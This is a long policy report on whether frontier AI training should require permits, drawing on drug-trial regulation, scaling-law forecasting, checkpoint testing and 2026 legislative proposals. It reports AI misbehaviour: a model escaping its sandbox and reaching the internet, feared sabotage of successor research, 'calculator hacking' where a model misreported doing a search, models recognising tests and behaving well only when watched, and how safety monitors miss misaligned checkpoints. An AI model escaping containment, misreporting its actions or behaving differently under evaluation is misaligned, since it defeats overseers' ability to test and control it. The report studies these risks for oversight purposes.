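Anthropic has delayed training its latest AI model and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Poor progress can therefore keep the training run from starting, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

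A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same report mentions METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though one day's trading is poor evidence.

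Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model assists research on its successors. This gives staff time to look for problems, because a model with a hidden flaw, or one that sabotages research as METR feared, could damage the next model before anyone notices. As with sentinel dosing, the wait protects people only if somebody examines the results and can refuse to go on.

Anthropic's position on pausing training has changed. Axios noted that Anthropic had previously committed to a pause if its models' abilities outgrew its precautions. In August, after OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November it was delaying a training run for its own reasons. A company can tighten or loosen a rule like this whenever it likes.

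Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone in September as a reason for common standards.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind also relies on internal approval. A 2025 comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, quotes the company's policy for models that reach an "alert threshold", a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. Staff draw up a response plan, and internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve it. This review takes place after the company has found a dangerous ability, so it comes later than a check before training.

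Company policies have long allowed for halting a model's development as well as its deployment. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting both if a company's precautions were inadequate. The policies typically called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. In 2026, companies went further by stopping some of their training and publicly describing what they had stopped.

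A contractor was handling the test that went wrong in Meta's accident in August. These policies can easily miss that kind of problem. A company can have excellent rules for its own computers and then send the model to somebody with worse ones. OpenAI said the same month that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier work.

### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic presented all these pauses as their own decisions. The law mostly requires companies to assess risks, publish their policies and report accidents, and it becomes much stricter once a model is on the market.

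The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval to start or continue the run. Developers must evaluate such models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

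California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The law also covers some of the period before release, because developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. However, each company writes its own framework and does not need the state's approval for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI, and does not appear to require a permit for training either.

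Executive Order 14409 provides for federal officials to have access to some models for up to 30 days before public release. That time is useful for testing a finished model, but by then training is over and the company's staff may have used the model for months. Access also doesn't by itself give officials the power to refuse a release.

OpenAI reads its duties in much the same way. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with the California law and the EU's code of practice, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the models it has released for the most serious risks. It assesses internal use in only some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

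None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. Amodei has called for legislation that would block the training of models above certain levels of ability unless safeguards had improved to match. Such legislation would create a new power.

Even without such a law, a court could conceivably stop a company. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party, according to thezvi, who was unsure whether the case had merit. Even if the court granted the order, it would apply to a product that already existed, like the seizure of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

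The table shows the position at the end of November 2026. The last column covers only the United States and the European Union.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who decides | Can an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No common standard; Anthropic wants better security and alignment before its next run | The company | No |
| Reinforcement learning | At OpenAI, a safety case and a written dissent, under guidelines it is still putting into practice | Senior research and safety leaders, each with a veto | No, though outside assessors can examine some of the evidence |
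| Testing for dangerous abilities | At OpenAI, isolation and monitoring that meet its security rules | The company | No |
| Internal use | At OpenAI, a safety review of the model and its safeguards | The company, with oversight from a board committee | No, though California receives summaries of the risks |
| Research on the next model | At Anthropic, a 14-day wait | The company | No |
| Release | Tests against the company's own thresholds, plus the reports that the law requires | The company | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |

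## Can smaller runs and checkpoints show that the next step in training is safe?

OpenAI's smaller runs in August 2026 were useful as a precaution only if developers can learn something about a large run from a small one. It is not obvious which quantity in AI training corresponds to the dose in a drug trial.

### What counts as a dose

A developer could raise at least five quantities in steps.

| Quantity | Can it rise gradually? | Can the developer reverse it? |
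|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Yes, from one checkpoint to the next | Yes, by going back to an earlier checkpoint, unless somebody has copied the later one |
| Measured capability | Only indirectly, and it may jump | Same as for computation |
| Tools and access, such as the internet | Yes, one tool or network at a time | Staff can withdraw the access, but cannot always undo what the model did with it |
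| Number of copies running | Yes | Staff can shut down the copies they control |
| Length of unsupervised work | Yes, from minutes to days | Staff can shorten later sessions, but the effects of earlier ones may remain |

More training computation changes the model itself, and usually its capability, while tools, copies and longer sessions change how much the same model can affect. In a drug trial, the three-hundredth patient takes the same compound as the first, so the early results apply to later patients. Similarly, good behavior by ten copies of a checkpoint is decent evidence about how a hundred copies would behave doing the same work separately. But if the developer trains the checkpoint for another month, the result is a different model, and the earlier tests are evidence about the old one.

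It therefore helps to raise one quantity at a time. A developer could stop training and give the checkpoint longer sessions before giving it more tools. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to get out of its sandbox, so half-hour sessions would probably not have revealed the problem. The quantities are hard to separate during reinforcement learning, because training changes the model while it practises with tools.

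### Forecasting the loss

Developers can predict one result of training, the model's *loss*, fairly well. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

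As developers use more computation, the loss tends to follow a curve called a scaling law:

L ≈ L∞ + a·C^−b

Here L is the loss and C is the computation. L∞ is a floor below which more computation cannot reduce the loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate L∞, a and b from smaller runs. Suppose L∞ is 0.6, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1. Then one unit of computation gives a loss of 1.0, ten units give 0.92, and a thousand give 0.80. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor.

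In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million, nearly eight times as large as the largest of those. The prediction was accurate, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, they could not detect a law.

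Forecasts further out were much worse. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mostly because the estimates of the floor differed. They also compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, and which one seemed better at very large sizes depended on whether both were assumed to have the same floor. Small runs are therefore a better basis for forecasting a modest increase in size than a jump of several orders of magnitude.

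### Why abilities can appear suddenly

Regulators care more about whether a model can, for instance, break into a well-protected computer than about how well it predicts text. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model succeeds at each one with probability p. It then completes the break-in with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 therefore raises the model's success rate on such tasks from 0.5 percent to 36 percent.

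Steady improvement in the steps thus produces sudden improvement in the task. If evaluators gave the weaker model 100 of these tasks, it would have about a 60 percent chance of completing none, and they might conclude that it lacked the ability. The formula is too simple because real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but the general problem remains.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these abilities are hard to predict because performance looks the same at all the smaller sizes. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An all-or-nothing score can jump while a score with partial credit rises smoothly.

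A good test programme would record both scores. The all-or-nothing score measures the danger, because the harm comes from completing the break-in, and the score for each step gives warning of it. Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it, so some surprises would remain.

Attempts to predict a model's performance on particular tasks from its loss have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

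A project called DataDecide, which used small models to compare 25 collections of training text, had a more encouraging result. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), it made results on several well-known tests more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the target model's computation. But DataDecide was designed to choose between collections. A developer can learn from small models that one collection will produce a model that is better at programming than another would, without learning whether either model will be good enough at programming to be dangerous.

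Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that an ability is forming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how small open models learn to continue a sequence they have already seen. This ability depends on an earlier mechanism that links each token to the one before it. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the mechanism in the Pythia models had reached about ten times its starting strength, but the models could still hardly copy a sequence. They copied well by the next checkpoint. In one version of OLMo, the mechanism was present at 8 billion tokens and the ability appeared at 12 billion.

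That would be a useful warning for a progression rule, because it would come before the dangerous ability appears. But the researchers knew which mechanism to look for, and nobody has a comparable list of mechanisms for hacking or deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, therefore limits the promise of early warning to cases where the mechanism forms before the ability shows in behaviour. The Pythia models also provided only one run for each configuration, so they could not show how much the timing varies between repeats of the same run.

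### Forecasting bad behaviour

A capable model is dangerous mainly if somebody misuses it or if it does things its developer did not want. In several recent experiments, researchers tried to forecast unwanted behaviour. They had some success predicting its direction but less predicting its size.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts this before training begins, by estimating how training data will affect an existing model. In one test, searches of the data for suspicious words or meanings predicted no change. The paper's method predicted that the model would show a hidden bias 23.2 percent of the time, and after training the model showed it 63.4 percent of the time. A developer using the method would have known to check for the bias, but would have expected it only about a third as often as it occurred.

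*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a harder test. It gives forecasters results from only the weaker models in a group, then asks them about the five most capable. The best method predicted better than chance which training data would make a model misbehave. When the researchers edited real training data in response to such warnings, the models often gave better answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether their behavior improved.

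Results from small models can also be misleading about larger ones. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, tends to behave badly at unrelated tasks too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measured this in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after harmful training on trivia. The average harmfulness score was 0.73 for the smallest model, 0.60 for the middle one and 0.80 for the largest. Extending the trend from the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the largest would be the least harmful.

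Larger models may be easier to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to reduce certain risks to a target level. For risky dispositions, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger needs about 30 percent as many examples. However, most of the improvement occurred among the smaller models, and it may not continue at the top of the range. One run of a model with 72 billion parameters seemed to reverse the trend, but two repeats with different random starting points did not. A company training its largest model usually gets one run, so it would not know whether a repeat would give a different result.

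Checkpoints avoid some of these problems, because the developer tests the actual model partway through training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers taught models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. The researchers looked for the safe checkpoints afterwards, but a developer could test checkpoints during a run and go back one when a test fails.

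Checkpoints can show this only if a test can detect the dangerous ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an automatic monitor on 312 checkpoints from four model families. One version missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 7 false alarms on the 216 safe ones, but it missed 4 of the 8 dangerous checkpoints in the Qwen family. A simpler version missed all eight because its alarm threshold was wrong for that family, even though it nearly always gave the dangerous Qwen checkpoints a higher risk score than the safe ones. In Mistral models, the simpler version flagged every safe checkpoint as dangerous. A monitor that performs well on average may therefore need recalibration before anyone uses it on a new model.

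OpenAI has tried forecasts on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model reply instead. They counted how often the new model misbehaved to predict how often it would do so after release. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. Its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

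The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this to differences between their test environment and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the simulation also failed to beat the simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That forecast does well when little changes between models, but a company has the least need for a forecast then.

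### Setting limits by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to training, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's own scores as log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, measured on a set of internal code that the company keeps out of training.

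| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Do "transformative" work in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

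Perplexity has some advantages as a threshold. A developer can forecast it before the run and measure it throughout pretraining. It also reflects improvements in methods that let a company train a stronger model with the same computation. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not reflect those improvements.

But the table describes abilities that people discovered afterwards. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict the scores at which they would appear, and that developers may not yet be testing for whatever appears next. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts, though it might still be a good point to pause training and examine the model.

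The score also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but, as Pachocki says, does not lower perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made nearly all of the progress between those two models without reaching it. The limit also would not have covered reinforcement learning, during which a model accidentally reached the internet in September.

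Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 0.8 per token, while another's average five characters and its loss is 1.0 per token. The second loss looks worse, but both equal 0.2 per character. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested reporting a score per byte of text instead. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model that can be compared directly with OpenAI's scores, but only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data.

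The choice of training data is a further difficulty. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. A company that trained its model on less code might get a worse score on OpenAI's test while losing little ability at other things. If better scores brought stricter rules, some company would eventually notice that it could avoid them this way.

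The floor is unknown too. Suppose the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.1 and a company wants to lower its model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70. This takes about four times as much computation if the floor is 0.3, but about 110 times as much if the floor is 0.6. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in ability. If so, evenly spaced limits on loss would not correspond to equal increases in danger.

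Outsiders also cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's private code, as Infocom reported, citing TechCrunch. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki named no first limit. His example of progress that might justify crossing one was a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, but Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

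On November 30, OpenAI added that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Using perplexity to decide when to stop and examine a model is better than treating a low enough capability score as proof of safety, but the examination itself has to rely on other measures.

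### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, whereas volunteers in a drug trial cannot choose to have healthy livers when a doctor examines them. Recent models are good at recognising tests.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of those from real conversations. Tests were often recognizable by their format, for instance when the task read like an exam question. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) compared 12 models and found that leading ones also distinguished tests from real use at rates well above chance.

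A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. In 1 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the alignment test, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one such evaluation. It also discusses work from September 2025 in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly. Covert behaviour fell, but the models became more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

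Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, recognises 99 percent of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. It will fail about one test in 10,000. It has about a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, although it would misbehave 10,000 times in a million real tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

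Smaller runs may not reveal whether a larger model will behave well only when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models with 2 billion parameters or fewer could hardly distinguish tests from real use. Size helped a little, but the training that turns a raw model into an assistant mattered more. A small model may pass a test because it is well behaved, while a larger one might get the same score because it recognizes the test and behaves as expected.

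More realistic tests reduce signs that a model knows it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations instead of traditional tests, these signs fell to within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in ordinary use. Realistic tests are harder to build for a model that uses tools, because they might require access to live systems, where the model could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the relevant code, records of earlier responses and read-only network services, a third model mistook the imitation for the real record 49.5 percent of the time, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

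A test can also stop working because it is too easy. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4. If two checkpoints both answer every question correctly, evaluators cannot tell from the test whether the later one is slightly or vastly better. Once a model passes, a company can no longer use the test to rule out a dangerous ability, and it needs a harder test ready before the next checkpoint.

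### Failures too rare to see

If evaluators run a checkpoint 10,000 times and see no serious failures, the rule of three implies that its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or around 300 failures in a million uses. A company running many copies of a model might reach a million uses quickly, so running more copies can expose a problem that was already present. Even the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies only if the tests resemble the later use.

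Adding more tests is a slow way to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a one in ten chance of including it.

Researchers can do somewhat better by measuring near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model does not give one during the test. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as questions are added, and extrapolates the trend. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such forecasts can extend to up to a thousand times more questions than were tested.

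Forecasts of this kind still assume that future questions will be like the old ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a related method on 7,725 questions, using 30 percent of them to predict the risk from the rest. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 original questions, so the two groups were much more alike than customers' questions are likely to be from one year to the next. People will also give a more capable model new kinds of work, and those who want to misuse it will look for questions that the evaluators left out.

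### Which risks a checkpoint test can bound

Some failures, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, are fairly common, quickly visible and likely to occur in the kind of work tested. Tests of a checkpoint can put a useful upper limit on how often these failures happen. If the checkpoint, tools and session length stay the same, the developer can run more copies in stages and expect the earlier results to remain relevant.

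Tests of ability are more one-sided. A checkpoint that breaks into a computer in a test has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools. Evaluators can therefore establish a minimum for what the model can do, whereas a safety decision usually requires knowing the maximum.

A clean checkpoint gives some reason to expect no large change over the next stretch of training if that stretch is short. Developers can shorten the stretches between checkpoints when internal signs or scores for partial success start to change. They should still contain each new checkpoint as though its abilities were unknown, because those abilities could jump between two tests. If containment holds, they can discard a bad checkpoint and return to the last good one.

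The tests cannot put an upper limit on bad behaviour that a model shows only when it believes it is not being tested, unless the evaluators can make the tests indistinguishable from real use. The tests also do not ensure their own safety, which depends on the sandbox and the people monitoring them.

The main obstacle to ruling out rare disasters is the number of tests required. A failure rate of 300 in a million might be tolerable for mistakes that staff can correct, but not for a model that copies itself to computers outside the company. To show with 95 percent confidence that a checkpoint does this less than once in a million runs, evaluators would need about three million runs in which it never does, and they would have to start again after the next round of training.

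## What would a permit to train require, and what are the objections?

Evaluators have to repeat much of their work after each round of training, so a permit to train would have to be a series of permissions, each covering part of a training run. *Certified Safe* describes the most complete scheme of this kind. In 2026, company heads, campaigners and members of Congress proposed several others, though most would mainly control what a company does with a model after training it.

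### The steps in *Certified Safe*

The scheme covers any model that a company plans to train using more than some large amount of computation. The company needs a training authorisation before it starts. The company describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the safety and security measures that it and the company have agreed on.

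The capability estimates are like the predicted temperatures that reactor operators check at each power level. Suppose a company forecasts that its model will complete 10 percent of a set of hacking exercises halfway through the run and 30 percent at the end. If the halfway checkpoint completes 40 percent, the regulator learns that the model is good at hacking and that the company's forecasts are unreliable. A useful authorisation would state in advance how large a gap between forecast and result stops the run. This limit is hard to choose because forecasts of abilities are often far off. A tight limit would stop many harmless runs, but loosening it enough to avoid this would mean it rarely stopped any run.

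While the company trains the model under monitoring, the company and the regulator write the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the model must meet before deployment. The regulator specifies each requirement, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets it. The FAA tries to settle this list early for an aircraft. Writing it during training lets the regulator add a requirement if a checkpoint has an unexpected ability. But by then the company has spent much of its money, and both sides may be tempted to choose requirements the model can meet.

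After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may deploy the model, and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

*Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including deployment inside the company, as one of the main difficulties. Internal use is harder to detect than a public sale, because an inspector may not know that engineers are already using an unapproved model to write code. The paper recommends better protection for whistleblowers and research on tracking large amounts of computing power. It also relies on the cost of training to keep the number of companies small. The most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024.

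### Amodei's principles and the speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on models that help build their successors, and rules that pace frontier AI development as a whole. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. The government could block a model that independent testing showed to be unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

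An assessment before training differs from a permit because a company could write a pessimistic assessment and start training anyway. The thresholds come closer to a progression rule because they could prevent the next run.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a much more capable model could not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and that an agency could extend the wait considerably. A fixed wait limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year, to about four at 90 days or six at 60 days, even if AI could do all the research for the next generation in an afternoon. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year.

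The wait does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last. It also applies only after a large gain in ability, so a company could try to avoid it by advancing in steps that are each too small to trigger it. Congress could prevent this by measuring each gain from the last model that had completed its wait.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill is much weaker than Amodei's principles. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill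 to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The FDA can hold a drug trial because evidence is missing, whereas a judge under Anthropic's draft would need evidence of an imminent disaster, which nobody is likely to have about a half-trained model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses a broader test, under which the government could block the deployment of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

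Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm that could come from leaving the model alone. The draft would in effect encourage the court to weigh the company's investment, which regulators were not supposed to do in the Fermi 1 case.

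Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

Critics compared it with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later reinforcement learning by the same developer. Each large developer would have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate.

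Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to be strict, because the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

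The bill's standard is more questionable. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. If officials value a life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

0.01 × 100,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The model easily meets the definition, which compares only the totals. Officials might still reasonably reject such a risk, particularly when the people who could die are not the ones who benefit.

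The computation threshold could also become outdated. The bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. *Certified Safe* reports that training computation had grown more than fourfold a year and that methods had improved about as quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the bill will no longer cover it.

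### Testing before release, emergency powers and a ban

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by AI companies and backed by the US government. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), the private body that polices American brokers. According to TechCentral, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted the voluntary stage because it carried no penalty. Carpenter and Ezell likewise argue that testing and a veto strengthen each other, since a regulator can insist on good tests when a company needs the results to proceed.

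The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a proposed bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on December 4. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the requirement applies before use, it could cover a model that never leaves the company. But testers cannot examine a model until somebody has trained at least part of it, so the bill would still need another way to decide whether training could begin.

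Another bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy handle approval before deployment, according to Biometric Update. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would be closer to a clinical hold. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take emergency action, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office (2026).

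The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. MeriTalk reports that it would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command. A new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

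| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A plan to train above a computation threshold | A regulator, before training and again before deployment | Agreed security measures to start, then every item on the certification basis |
| Amodei's principles | A plan to train an advanced model or use it internally | The company assesses the risk, and the government can block an unsafe model | Independent tests, plus safety thresholds that rise with ability |
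| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from the largest developers | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with outside assessment for the very largest developers | Licensed organisations assess the precautions | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Hassabis's standards body | The approaching release of a frontier model | The body, at first without power to refuse | A test protocol for hacking, biological and deception risks |
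| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use or deployment of a dangerous system | Independent testers examine the system | Safety testing, with a ban on the most dangerous systems |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | Congress sets the ban and a new department enforces it | No development until rules exist, and never any superintelligence |

Only *Certified Safe* would clearly require a company to get approval before each large training run. The Sanders–Casar pause could lead to permits, depending on the rules that end it.

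### What an IND for training would contain

The following table matches the parts of an IND, and the rules around it, with their nearest counterparts in AI training. The comparison is original to this report, not taken from a statute or proposal.

| Drug testing | Nearest counterpart in AI training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs | None | No law forbids training a model, so a developer needs no exemption |
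| Animal studies | Smaller runs, earlier models and earlier checkpoints | Fairly well over a short stretch, poorly for new abilities |
| Ingredients and manufacture | Training data, methods, code and protection of the weights | Fairly well, though two runs with the same recipe can behave differently |
| First dose and later increases | Computation, tools, number of copies and length of sessions | Partly, because more training changes the product itself |
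| Protocol with stopping rules | A plan for the run, its checkpoints and the results that would pause it | Well in form, but developers have no common standard for what stops a run |
| Institutional review board | Embedded evaluators, or the employee who writes a dissent at OpenAI | Poorly, since neither can refuse the run |
| Thirty days for the FDA to object | None before training | Hassabis's 30 days come before release |
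| Clinical hold | An order under the AI Kill Switch Act, or a judge's order under Anthropic's draft | Partly, but Congress has passed neither |
| Reports of serious reactions | Incident reports, as in California | Fairly well, if somebody notices the incident |
| Informed consent | None for people outside the company | There is no counterpart |

The first row is important because, without a ban like the one on shipping unapproved drugs, a developer could ignore a permit whose terms it disliked. A training permit would therefore have to be an exemption from a general prohibition with a clear boundary.

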